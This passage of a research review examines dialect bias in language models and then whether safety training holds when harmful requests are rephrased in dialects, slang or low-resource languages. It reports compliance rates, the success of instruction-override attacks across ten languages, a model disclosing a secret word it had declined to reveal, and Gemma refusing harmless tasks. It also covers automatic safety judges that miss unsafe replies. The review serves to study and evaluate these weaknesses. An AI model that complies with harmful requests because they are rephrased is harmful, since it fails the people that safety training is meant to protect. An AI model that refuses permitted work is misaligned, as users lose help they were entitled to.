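|---|---|---|
| Email, formality score | 60.2 | 63.1 |
| Email, grade level | 9.6 | 9.9 |
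| Job application, formality score | 66.0 | 67.7 |
| Job application, grade level | 13.3 | 13.7 |

These differences are small, less than half a school grade. A reader comparing two emails would probably not notice them. The 27 resignation letters were too few for a reliable result.

Some of the effect may come from a change in the request itself. One student had asked for help writing an email to a professor, and GPT-4's women-associated rewrite asked the chatbot to "guide me on how to write" it. A sensible reply might contain advice as well as a draft. In another example, a request to compose an email "together" got a reply that opened with "I'd be happy to help you". Friendly openings like this lower the formality score even if the email itself is just as formal, because the score falls when a text has more verbs and pronouns relative to nouns. Raters judged that 57 of 60 rewrites kept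 the original task, but they found the women-associated rewrites less realistic, at 3.35 out of 5 compared with 4.33 for the men-associated ones.

Politeness is the best evidence that the models weren't simply mirroring the prompt's style. The women-associated prompts contained at least seven times as many politeness markers as the men-associated ones, but the replies to both were about equally polite. Longer prompts also tended to get shorter replies. Some features, such as hedging, did carry over. GPT-4's emails averaged 1.5 hedges after women-associated wording and 1.0 after men-associated wording. This agrees with the evidence on convergence, in which models copied some parts of a user's style much more than others.

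The best-known estimate of mirroring comes from Van Koevering, who told Dunham (2026), in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*, that it accounted for "a third or less" of the effect. The figure comes from regressions that predict the complexity of a reply from the complexity of its prompt. The strongest relationship, for the number of different words in job applications, explained 34% of the variation among all replies, which is different from explaining a third of the difference between the two versions.

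Mirroring could cause the entire difference between the two groups and still explain very little of the variation among replies. If the grade levels of job applications have a standard deviation of 2, their variance is 4. A difference of 0.4 grades between two equally sized groups contributes (0.4/2)² = 0.04 to that variance, or 1%. To find how much of the difference mirroring causes, the researchers would need to measure how much the gap shrinks when the two prompts are equally complex. Their analysis of copied features such as hedges comes closer to this, and it found that copying explained only part of the effect, for a few measures.

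Van Koevering also told Dunham that an AI judge preferred the replies to men-associated prompts "most of the time". On competence, the judge rated 67 of 103 comparisons a tie. It chose the reply to the men-associated prompt in 25 and the reply to the women-associated prompt in 11. All the comparisons used GPT-4's replies, so they provide little evidence about the other three models.

To separate wording from stated identity, Van Koevering and Field told GPT-4 to sign each document with a common man's or woman's name. The wording still affected complexity, but the name had no significant effect. If GPT-4 wrote more simply for users it took to be women, a woman's name should have had some effect. But a name at the end of a letter is a weak cue, since people also draft letters for others.

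Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use the wording as a sign of gender. Their evidence is that a classifier best detected both the wording and the gender of the name at the same layer of a small Llama model. But one layer can hold many unrelated kinds of information, and the classifier detected the wording equally well whichever gender the name suggested. The simpler explanation is that the model responds to hedges and tag questions directly, whoever writes them. The study did not test slang or dialect, although Van Koevering told Dunham that slang might have a similar effect.

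## Where in training does the preference for standard language come from?

The preference for standard language seems to start in pretraining, and later training adds to it. Text in African American English (AAE) is scarce in pretraining data, and models rarely reproduce AAE grammar even before developers turn them into chatbots. Reward models then tend to give higher scores to answers in standard English. Nobody knows how much each stage contributes, because researchers have rarely retrained a model with only one stage changed.

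### Dialect in pretraining text

In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues searched 12 public pretraining collections for AAE, using a classifier that guesses a text's variety from its wording. In most of them, the classifier flagged between 7 and 180 of every 100,000 documents. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text, it flagged fewer than one in 100,000.

Even these figures are probably too high. Three native speakers read a sample of the flagged texts from C4, a widely used collection of web pages. They found AAE features in 45% of the texts to which the classifier gave its lowest confidence scores, and in only 23% of those to which it gave its highest. Many of the texts without AAE features were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The classifier can also miss AAE, for example when a mostly standard article quotes a speaker, but these misses are unlikely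 to offset the texts it wrongly flags.

The AAE that does get into C4 often doesn't reflect how people speak. The native speakers judged 51% of the texts with AAE features unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-written, and others came from company accounts or forum users exaggerating the dialect. About 12% of the flagged documents shared a run of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. Training on such material might be one reason raters found GPT-4's imitations of dialect exaggerated, although nobody has tested this.

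Filtering removes some of the AAE. The makers of C4 dropped every page that contained a word from a list of offensive terms. By Deas and colleagues' counts, this removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those flagged as AAE. The missing "is", as in "he running", was the most common AAE feature before filtering and much less common afterwards.

Newer filters use classifiers or language models to score a text's quality, language or toxicity. Deas and colleagues ran 16 of them on web texts in AAE and in standard English, and 13 were more likely to remove the AAE. This comparison doesn't isolate dialect, because the two sets of texts had different content and the AAE texts were about a third shorter. A filter that removes song lyrics regardless of dialect, for example, would also remove a lot of AAE. In a second test, 11 of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of AAE conversations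 than AAE tweets or lyrics. But few such transcripts are online, so loosening the filters would not by itself add much everyday AAE to the training data.

A default can also form without any stigma. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, counted 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as words ending in "-ize" and "-ise". American spellings made up 73% to 87% in six pretraining collections. In 21 datasets for later training, American forms made up 76% overall and 81% in the data about preferences and safety. For all ten models tested, British forms were harder to predict in otherwise identical text. British English is a prestigious standard variety, so a form can seemingly become the default just by being more common. AAE is far scarcer than British English, accounting for less than one document in 500, while British forms still account for roughly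 a quarter of the cases.

### What models learn before they become chatbots

Base models, which have only been through pretraining, already predict AAE less accurately than standard English. Yang measured this on problems that AAE speakers had rewritten from standard English. Across nine base models, the prediction error was higher for AAE by an average of 0.56 per token on a natural-log scale, which means that a typical token in the AAE version received about 57% of the probability of one in the standard version.

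Yang also looked at how each text would change a model that trained on it. The AAE and standard versions of the same problem produced changes with a similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated problems in standard English. This suggests that what a model learns from standard text may carry over poorly to AAE. However, deleting 15% of the characters from a standard problem had nearly the same effect (0.36), so the model may simply be reacting to unfamiliar spelling. Yang didn't train any models, so couldn't show that more AAE in pretraining would close either gap.

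A base model could find AAE hard to predict and still copy it from a prompt. To find out, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, wrote 287 requests in standard English and several other varieties. They then followed ten series of open models whose developers had released a version after each stage of training. Their measure of convergence was

ratio = (dialect in replies to the dialect request − dialect in replies to the standard request) / (dialect in the dialect request − dialect in the standard request)

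The amount of dialect in a text is measured here as the share of places where a dialect feature could appear and does. If the two requests differ by 40 percentage points and the replies by 4, the ratio of the reply difference to the request difference is 0.1. The measure excludes any wording that a reply copied from the request.

The base version of OLMo 2 7B, a small open model, had a convergence score of 0.171 for British spelling but only 0.022 for AAE, so later training had very little AAE to remove. Convergence in the base model already followed the varieties' social prestige, with British English near the top and AAE near the bottom. Later training lowered convergence for nearly all the varieties but barely changed their order. This is the best evidence that the preference begins in pretraining, although it comes from small and medium-sized open models.

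### Reward models

If reward models favour standard English, chatbots trained on their scores will tend to favour it too. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. A reward model is correct when it scores the better answer higher. The researchers then used rules to convert the prompts and answers into AAE, changing the grammar and respelling words to match their pronunciation, and ran the test again.

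All 17 models were less accurate in AAE, by 1 to 7 percentage points and by 4 on average. Twelve of these losses were statistically significant. In one example, someone asks where to have a sick dog put down. One model preferred a sympathetic reply that suggested talking to a vet when the answers were in standard English, but a flat refusal to help when they were in AAE. The rules had left the question unchanged, so the difference must have come from the wording of the answers.

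Mire and colleagues also tested whether reward models encourage a chatbot to match the user's dialect. After an AAE prompt, all 17 models scored the standard answer higher than its AAE version, by an average of 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations depending on the model. After a standard prompt, the gap in favour of the standard answer was 0.39 to 0.96. The gap was smaller after the AAE prompt in 13 models, but usually only slightly, so the user's dialect made little difference to which answer scored higher.

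The study's main weakness is that it used rules to convert text into AAE. In its example of a question about blood tests, the rules turned "upload" into "uploat", and a reward model could score that lower without penalizing AAE in general. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models scored the standard version higher, nine scored the AAE version higher, and two showed no clear difference. That test was also imperfect, because the texts were mostly tweets and the models scored them without a prompt. Still, its mixed results leave only weak evidence that reward models generally penalize AAE.

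Yang tested ten newer reward models by changing the dialect of the question and keeping the answer the same, and found that the favoured variety depended on the task. This doesn't contradict the finding that reward models steer replies towards standard English, because Yang didn't vary the dialect of the answers. The differences were also small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. It is still unknown whether newer reward models favour standard answers to AAE questions.

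### From stage to stage

Kou and colleagues traced where in training replies lose the user's style across ten series of models. The British-spelling score of OLMo 2 7B fell from 0.171 to 0.120 with instruction tuning and to 0.058 with preference training. It was 0.060 after a final stage, which rewarded correct answers to checkable problems. The models also stopped matching informal writing but still matched formal requests. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) reports a similar result, with a base version of Llama 3.1 coming closest to the range of styles in human writing.

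The models could still write AAE after later training, which had mainly changed what they do by default. When Kou and colleagues asked OLMo 2 7B to reply in the user's variety of English, it used AAE features at 57% of the rate in authentic text, compared with about 1% without that instruction.

Replies alone can't show whether preference training treats all dialects alike, since a model that answers everybody in standard English may still lean further from one dialect than from another. Kou and colleagues therefore compared each model's probabilities before and after preference training. These models used direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. For each dialect, the researchers calculated

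matching bonus = (gain of the dialect reply over the standard reply, after a dialect request) − (the same gain, after a standard request)

"Gain" means how much more training raised the log probability of the dialect reply, averaged over its tokens. The subtraction matters because training might make AAE replies less likely no matter who is asking. Only a negative bonus shows that the model became less likely to use AAE with AAE speakers in particular.

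For AAE, the bonus was negative in nine of the ten series. Preference training favoured matching British and Australian spelling by 0.020 per token relative to matching AAE and Singlish, after adjusting for how likely each reply was before that training. That is about 2% per token, but over a 50-token reply it multiplies the relative probability by 2.7.

This result is tentative because the researchers chose the test after seeing some of the data, and their planned analysis gave a clear result in only two of the ten series. In the largest OLMo 2 model, the unadjusted difference was in the opposite direction. The researchers had also predicted that preference training would widen the gap in convergence between prestigious and stigmatised varieties, but it didn't.

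The closest thing to a direct experiment is a retraining of OLMo 2 1B with extra preference pairs that marked an AAE or Singlish answer as better than its standard version. Adding up to 20,000 pairs had no measurable effect on features that did not appear in the training pairs. With 60,000, a third of the data, the convergence ratio for those features rose by 0.043 on average, and the model also began to answer standard English prompts in dialect. Preference data can therefore change the default, but only in large amounts. In the original data for the 7B model, less than 1% of prompts contained anything that looked like dialect.

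### Six models and 17,479 tweets

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* measures the preference in six finished open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, including Gemma 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.1. Google's Gemini translated the study's 17,479 African American English (AAE) tweets into standard English and then back into AAE, giving three versions of each tweet.

The third text helps to check the translation. Each model labeled every text as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers kept the cases where both AAE versions got the same label. The standard version got a different label in 13% of these cases for Gemma 3 and 48% for Llama 3.1, and translation mistakes are a less likely cause of these differences. Llama's labels also often differed between the two AAE versions, so some of its 48% is probably due to inconsistent labeling.

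For the main test, the researchers cut each tweet and its standard translation into an opening and an ending. They then calculated how probable each model considered both endings after both openings:

*b*(standard) = log [P(standard ending | standard opening) / P(AAE ending | standard opening)]

*b*(AAE) = log [P(AAE ending | AAE opening) / P(standard ending | AAE opening)]

LP = average of [*b*(standard) − *b*(AAE)]

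Each *b* is positive when the model gives a higher probability to the ending that matches the opening. Suppose a model gives the standard ending a probability of 8% and the AAE ending 1% after a standard opening, and 6% and 3% after the AAE opening. Then *b*(standard) is log 8, or 2.08, and *b*(AAE) is log 0.5, or −0.69. The LP score for this pair is 2.08 + 0.69 = 2.77. A higher score means a stronger overall preference for standard text.

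All six models had positive scores, from 35 for Llama 3.1 to 89 for Gemma 3. These scores are much larger than 2.77 because a real ending has many tokens and the formula does not divide by length. In every model, the scores were highest for tweets with sentence-level constructions, especially double negatives such as "ain't nobody", which linguists call negative concord. Unusual spelling can't easily explain that, since "ain't" and "nobody" are common words with settled spellings. But a tweet with negative concord may contain other AAE features, and the researchers did not separate them.

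### What a low probability leaves open

The study concludes that models default to standard English whatever dialect the user writes in. The LP score cannot establish this, because a model that responds to the user's dialect can get the same score as one that ignores it:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of standard over AAE ending, after a standard opening | 8 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Odds of standard over AAE ending, after an AAE opening | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
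| LP score | log 8 + log 2 = 2.77 | log 4 + log 4 = 2.77 |
| Response to dialect, *b*(standard) + *b*(AAE) | log 8 − log 2 = 1.39 | log 4 − log 4 = 0 |

An AAE opening makes Model A, the one from the worked example, four times more favourable to the AAE ending, but has no effect on Model B. The LP score can't distinguish the two models because it adds up the preference for standard text after both openings. Adding the two *b* values instead of subtracting them would show the difference. Kou and colleagues' matching bonus makes the same kind of comparison between dialect and standard requests, but it measures the effect of training rather than the finished model's preference.

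AAE endings can also have low probabilities without any bias against the dialect, because non-standard spellings are rare in any context. This is partly because there are several to choose from. Someone might write "Imma", "Ima" or "I'ma" where standard English has "I'm going to". Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to an AAE form, divided equally between the three spellings. Each gets 20% and the standard phrase gets 40%, so the standard phrase comes first even though the model gives AAE a higher total probability. One of the study's examples of a model "correcting" AAE is a tweet that capitalises almost every word and ends with "Hang Upp". Few models would predict that ending, so the example is weak evidence of how they treat dialect.

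Having models pick one of the two endings gives more direct evidence. On a separate set of 2,000 pairs, the six models chose the AAE ending 38% of the time on average after an AAE opening and 16% after a standard one. They preferred standard English in both cases, but the user's dialect apparently affected how strongly.

In the choice test, an ending taken from the other version can repeat or skip a word where it joins the opening, and a model may reject it for that reason. When the researchers cut the sentences at their midpoints instead, Phi-4's rate of choosing AAE after AAE rose from 40% to 60%. Bad joins could therefore account for part of the difference between 38% and 16%. The results are also unstable. Gemma 3 chose AAE after AAE 63% of the time in the original audit but 43% on the separate set. It also had the highest LP score, and it ranked as both the most and the least biased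 of the six models, depending on the measure.

These results are compatible with the near absence of AAE in chatbots' actual replies. When the user writes in AAE, Model A's probability of the AAE ending relative to the standard one rises fourfold, but the standard ending is still twice as probable. If the model always writes the more probable ending, its replies will contain no AAE, even though the user's dialect changes its probabilities.

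### Changing the preference from inside

The researchers also tried to change the preference without retraining, by altering the models' internal activity. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called its state. For each of 7,000 pairs of openings, the researchers subtracted the state at the end of the standard opening from the state at the end of the AAE one. At each layer, they averaged these differences and scaled the result to a length of 1 to get that layer's dialect direction.

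If each state had only two numbers, the first pair might give a difference of (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0) and the second (4, 5) − (2, 3) = (2, 2). The average difference is (2, 1), or about (0.89, 0.45) when scaled to length 1. Adding this to a state moves it from values typical of standard English towards values typical of AAE.

To decide which layers to change, they used causal tracing. They added random noise to the model's representation of AAE features, such as "ain't", which disrupted the dialect cue. Then they restored the original state at one layer and measured how far the model moved back towards the AAE ending. After doing this for every layer on 1,200 sentences, they chose the four layers where restoring the state helped most. While the model ran, they changed those layers according to

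new state = old state + *β* × *w* × dialect direction

Here *β* is the overall strength, and *w* gives more weight to the layers that mattered more in the tracing. The table shows how often each model then chose the AAE ending in the 2,000-pair test.

| Model | AAE opening, unsteered | AAE opening, steered | Standard opening, unsteered | Standard opening, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 58.3% | 10.9% | 11.3% |
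| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 56.9% | 20.3% | 21.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.5% | 50.1% | 11.4% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 43.8% | 66.2% | 24.5% | 27.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 42.9% | 61.0% | 17.1% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3% | 65.4% | 11.4% | 12.3% |

Steering raised the share of AAE endings by 18 to 24 points after AAE openings, but changed it by less than 3 points after standard openings. So steering made the models respond more to the dialect of the opening, rather than simply increasing their preference for AAE. Awkward joins between openings and endings can't explain the gain, because the items were the same for the steered and unsteered models.

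Steering hardly changed the models' general ability. Scores on MMLU and on a set of school mathematics problems changed by at most 2.5 points, which is within the margin of error. Five of the models predicted standard text almost as well as before, but Phi-3's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by 19%. The strongest steering also made Phi-4 worse at continuing standard language, as its rate of choosing the standard ending after a standard opening fell from 89% to 68%.

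Three native AAE speakers from the research team compared steered and unsteered endings for 200 openings without knowing which was which. They judged the steered ending a better match for the writer's dialect in 73% of cases and the unsteered one in 10%. They found exaggerated AAE in 5% of the steered endings, compared with 35% of the unsteered ones.

Steering four random layers achieved between 30% and 70% of the reduction in LP score, depending on the model, so the preference is probably not confined to a few layers.

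Steering is a possible remedy, but it can't show when in training the preference arose, because the researchers tested only finished chat models. The base versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 70B are public, so someone could run the same tests on them to see how much of the preference existed before instruction tuning.

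## Does safety training hold when a request is phrased differently?

Safety training often carries over to other languages and dialects, but how well depends heavily on the model. In tests published in October 2026, two open models gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of harmful requests translated into dozens of languages. Another model gave no harmful answers to the original English requests but gave them to about 14% of the translated ones. There is much less evidence about dialects such as African American English (AAE), and the boldest claim about them relies on a comparison that doesn't isolate the effect of dialect.

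### Mismatched generalisation

In pretraining, a model learns to read many kinds of language, because the text comes from all over the internet. It learns to refuse from far fewer examples, and *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) describes the existing data as heavily centred on English. A model may therefore understand a harmful request but not have learned to refuse it in that dialect or language. Alexander Wei and colleagues named this problem mismatched generalisation in 2023.

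A missing refusal only does harm if the model is able to help. In a simplified form,

P(harmful answer) = P(model can do what the request asks) × P(model doesn't refuse | it can)

Some invented figures show what follows from this:

| How the model handles the language | Can do it | Doesn't refuse | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands it well, with plenty of safety training | 100% | 5% | 5% |
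| Understands it well, with little safety training | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| Barely understands it | 10% | 90% | 9% |

The risk of unsafe answers should be greatest in languages that a model handles well but that appeared rarely in its safety training. A model can become less safe in a language for a while as it gets better at it, if its safety training doesn't cover that language well enough.

Results from *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) fit this pattern. The study gave models 440 requests that a developer might want them to decline, then repeated the test with the requests translated. The table shows how often four of the models complied.

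| Model | English | French | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 74% | 18% |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | 26% | 74% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | 27% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 32% | 31% |

Mistral 7B struggled with Tamil, so it could rarely help. Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B could hold a conversation in Tamil, and they complied far more often in Tamil than in English. GPT-4o, the most capable of the four, behaved almost the same in all three languages. Its 30% compliance rate also covers requests on subjects such as legal advice, which some developers allow, so it doesn't measure serious harm.

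A model may understand a request, recognise the danger in it, and still give an unsafe answer. *ACTR* (2026), a study of models that write out their reasoning before they answer, found cases in which a model identified the risk while reasoning in English and then answered unsafely in the user's language. Extra training reduced unsafe answers, including in Swahili, Javanese, Bulgarian and Vietnamese, which were not in the training data. The benefits of safety training can evidently extend to languages it did not cover.

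### The claim that dialect lowers refusals

Irti Haq and Belén Saldías of the University of Washington make the strongest claim about dialect. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, a paper they presented at the FAccT conference on fairness in June 2026, they describe a "dialect jailbreak", arguing that writing in African American English or Singlish lowers a model's refusals to near zero and produces less sanitised text.

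Two models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B, were asked to respond in one sentence to each of 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. All the tasks were harmless.

Each task came with six versions of the instruction. In three, the user wrote in standard English and claimed to be a white, Black or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. The other three stated no identity, and one was in AAE, one in Singlish and one in standard English. The unfinished sentence was always in standard English.

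Qwen never refused, so the refusal results describe Gemma alone. Each row of the table covers 2,201 replies.

| Instruction | Soft refusals | Hard refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English, says he is Black | 630 | 7 | 28.9% |
| Standard English, says he is white | 440 | 15 | 20.7% |
| Standard English, says he is Singaporean | 408 | 6 | 18.8% |
| AAE, no stated identity | 116 | 3 | 5.4% |
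| Standard English, no stated identity | 95 | 5 | 4.5% |
| Singlish, no stated identity | 16 | 2 | 0.8% |

The refusal rate does fall sharply between the user who says he is Black (28.9%) and the user who writes in AAE (5.4%). But two things change between those rows, because the stated identity disappears and the dialect appears. The plain standard version makes it possible to separate them:

28.9% → 4.5% (remove the stated identity) → 5.4% (write in AAE)

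For AAE, removing the identity accounts for the whole drop in refusals. Gemma refused slightly more often in AAE than in plain standard English, though a difference of 19 replies could easily be chance. For Singlish, the refusal rate fell from 18.8% to 0.8%. Removing the identity accounts for about four-fifths of that drop, and switching from standard English to Singlish accounts for the remaining 3.7 points.

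The statistical analysis hides this because it classes plain standard English as the "implicit" way of signalling a white identity, so its "implicit" effect combines dialect with the absence of a biography. Including a user who says he is Black and also writes in AAE would have helped. AAE alone can't substitute for a stated identity, since three models asked to guess the user's race in Tonneau and colleagues' test answered "Black" for fewer than 15% of AAE prompts. However, Hofmann and colleagues found that AAE can trigger racial stereotypes even when the prompt never mentions race.

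The 3.7-point difference for Singlish is too large to be chance, but it comes from a single instruction repeated 2,201 times. That instruction used the word "answer" where the other versions used "response", and that small change might have made the task clearer to Gemma. Testing several Singlish instructions written by native speakers would show whether Singlish itself or the wording of that one instruction caused the difference.

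### What Gemma's refusals were

Of Gemma's 1,743 refusals, 1,705 (98%) were soft. Gemma typically asked the user to finish the prompt or provide more context, which is a natural response to half a sentence and suggests confusion about the task more than caution about its subject. Haq and Saldías argue that a real need for clarification would be equally common in every condition, because the unfinished sentences were the same. But the instructions differed, and an irrelevant remark about being a sales executive could make it less clear what the user wanted.

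A soft refusal burdens the user, who has to ask again, but it isn't good evidence about safety training. Only 38 replies were outright refusals, and the three for AAE and five for plain standard English are far too few to compare. Both models also ran without a separate filter, so the results don't show how filters would behave.

The comparison between users who said they were Black and those who said they were white is much stronger, though it tests stated identity rather than dialect. The two instructions differed by one word, and Gemma refused 28.9% of the time for one and 20.7% for the other. On 706 of the unfinished sentences, Gemma complied in some conditions and refused in others, so the subject alone cannot explain its refusals.

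### Less sanitised answers

To measure how sanitised the answers were, Haq and Saldías used a classifier that estimates the probability that a text portrays its subject negatively. They subtracted the score of the original Wikipedia text from the score of the model's answer:

gap = negativity of the answer − negativity of the Wikipedia text

The gap is the score of the model's answer minus the score of Wikipedia's sentence. If the answer scores 0.35 and the sentence 0.40, the gap is −0.05, meaning the model softened the content. The gap was 0.006 higher for AAE and 0.016 higher for Singlish than for plain standard English. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a reader would be unlikely to notice either difference.

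The paper's main example, about a former US congressman who went to prison for misusing campaign funds, doesn't support the claim. The paper says the dialect versions produced blunter answers and quotes a phrase about his conviction for corruption. But in the paper's own list of answers, that phrase comes from Qwen's reply to plain standard English. Gemma's reply to the Singlish instruction mentions neither a conviction nor prison.

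The study included no harmful requests, so even a large effect on its tasks would not show that dialect gets a model to comply with them. Haq and Saldías acknowledge this in their limitations and leave the question to later work.

### Harmful requests in slang and dialect

Xie and colleagues rewrote 440 potentially harmful requests in slang and in what they call "uncommon dialects", and gave each version to eight models. The last two columns show the change in percentage points from the original wording.

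| Model | Did what the original asked | Slang | Uncommon dialects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +12 | +14 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | +9 | +10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | +5 | +3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | +3 | +6 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | 0 | +12 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | −4 | −1 |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | −4 | −4 |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | −11 | 0 |

On average, slang raised compliance by about 1 percentage point and dialect raised it by 5. With 440 requests per version, changes of less than about 6 points could easily be chance. The only clear changes were increases for GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B in both slang and dialect, an increase for OpenChat in dialect, and a decrease for Mistral in slang.

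GPT-4o was the steadiest model when requests were translated, yet slang and dialect affected it more than most of the others. OpenAI may have trained it on harmful requests in many languages but few in informal English. The rewriting may also have made some requests sound less serious or changed what they asked for. The study can't distinguish these explanations. It also groups the dialects together, so it gives no separate figure for AAE or Singlish.

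These models are now more than two years old. A more recent test, *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* (Xu, 2026), found that when requests were written in Shanghainese and Cantonese, the dialect itself was not the main cause of safety failures.

### Ten languages in a joint test

Another language is a harder test of safety training than a dialect, since Kiswahili shares far less with standard English than AAE does. Weak refusals in a distant language therefore don't imply weak refusals in a dialect of English, though they do show the limits of how safety training generalizes.

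The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, published in January 2026, tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Government institutes ran the tests, led by Singapore with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK.

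The full set had 699 prompts, some of them benign, in five categories: privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime, and attempts to override a model's instructions. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts in total, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the translations. People who knew each language marked whether each reply was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and whether it was a refusal. A third model judged the same replies.

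On average, people accepted 85.1% of Model A's replies and 73.7% of Model B's, though the report does not say which model is which. Acceptance was generally slightly lower in other languages than in English, but always within about 10 to 15 percentage points. The choice of model therefore mattered about as much as the choice of language.

Differences between languages were larger within categories than overall. Both models were weakest at resisting attempts to override their instructions, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable replies to only about half of these prompts. Japan's team reported that such attempts succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and against the other 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English.

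English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, people accepted English replies less often than those in the best other language, by about 8 points for Model A and 14 for Model B. French and English differed by only about 1 point overall, but French did better on questions about private information and English did better on attempts to override instructions.

The models' scores differed most in Kiswahili, by up to 31 points in a category. Some failures reflected weak language ability, with replies that mixed Kiswahili with English, repeated the prompt or answered a different question. In other cases the safeguard failed, as when a model declined to reveal a secret word but disclosed it in the same reply. A reply had to be both relevant and safe to be acceptable, so a low score can reflect either kind of failure.

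The institutes present their results as indicative. They ran the full test once per language and had few annotators for most languages. They finished in early 2025, so both models are old.

### When people and automatic judges disagree

Most safety tests use a model to judge the replies, because human review is slow and expensive. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science found that its model judge disagreed with human reviewers in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages tested. The disagreement rate was 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin.

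The most common cause of disagreement between the judge and the human annotator was a reply that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. For example, one user had a lock of hair from a named person and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The reply advised legal caution but also explained what the test would need. The judge accepted it because of the warning, while the annotator thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

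Detailed figures for 400 Japanese replies per model show how much this can matter:

| | One model | The other model |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable replies, according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable replies, according to the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Unacceptable replies that the judge missed | 40 | 19 |
| Acceptable share, according to people | 80% | 93% |
| Acceptable share, according to the judge | 90% | 97% |

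The judge never rejected a reply that people accepted, so all of its errors on this measure made the models look safer. It missed about half of one model's unacceptable replies and almost two-thirds of the other's. Using only this judge would have put the first model's failure rate at 10% instead of 20%.

For the same two models, the judge also missed 85 and 74 refusals that people identified. Annotators noted that replies in Japanese, Korean, French and Farsi tend to avoid a blunt "no", which could make refusals harder to detect. In Kiswahili, the judge missed even a reply that began with the words for "Sorry, I can't".

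Human labels are also an imperfect standard. Korean reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they saw a reply again. French and English annotators gave different verdicts on replies with similar content. The Japanese annotators could see the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have made the two agree more often than in a blind test.

### Refusal rates in less-resourced languages

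In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) gave harmful requests to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and found some of the largest gaps between languages. The table shows how often the model complied. The resource class, from 0 to 5, reflects how much text and software exists for a language.

| Language | Resource class | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9% |
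| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5% |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9% |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0% |

Compliance rises as resources fall, as mismatched generalisation would predict for a model that understands all five languages. But the model may not understand them all. An automatic judge labelled the replies, and Ivanova defines compliance as everything that isn't a refusal:

compliance = 1 − refusal

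A confused or meaningless reply in Tajik therefore counts as compliance, even if it would help nobody. For Belarusian, Ivanova also reports how often an attack succeeded, and that figure is lower, at 16%. Qwen2.5 is also an old model now, and no native speaker had checked the machine-translated requests.

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) tested a model with 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, and the model refused all of them. However, 96% of these refusals were of low quality, and the model often failed to engage with the prompt at all. It was also unhelpful on 74% of harmless prompts. The model may have produced nothing harmful because it could hardly write Hausa.

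Meaningless replies can thus push a model's score towards 92% compliance in one study and 100% refusal in another, depending on how the researchers count them. *TukaBench* (2026), a test in African languages, avoids this by counting off-target replies separately. It found the strongest explicit refusals in Swahili (also called Kiswahili), one of the weaker languages in the government test. The two tests used different prompts, so a language's ranking in one test may not hold in others.

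*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) checks comprehension as well as safety in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. It calculates

gap = harmful answers in the language − harmful answers in English

GPT-4o mini gave harmful answers 18% of the time in English and 41% in Yoruba. Aya 101's rate was 35 points lower in Yoruba than in English, but it understood only 28% of the Yoruba prompts, so the lower rate doesn't show that it was safer. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rates were almost the same in both languages.

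The Pidgin results are especially relevant to dialect because Nigerian Pidgin takes most of its vocabulary from English. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B both had 15-point gaps in Pidgin. Familiar vocabulary evidently doesn't guarantee that safety training will carry over, although AAE and Singlish are generally closer to standard English than Pidgin.

### Newer models in 60 languages

The most recent broad test is more encouraging. Neuwinger and colleagues expanded 200 harmful English requests into a set covering 60 languages and included harmless requests with similar phrasing. The table gives results for six leading open models.

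| Model | Harmful answers, original English | Harmful answers, translated | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
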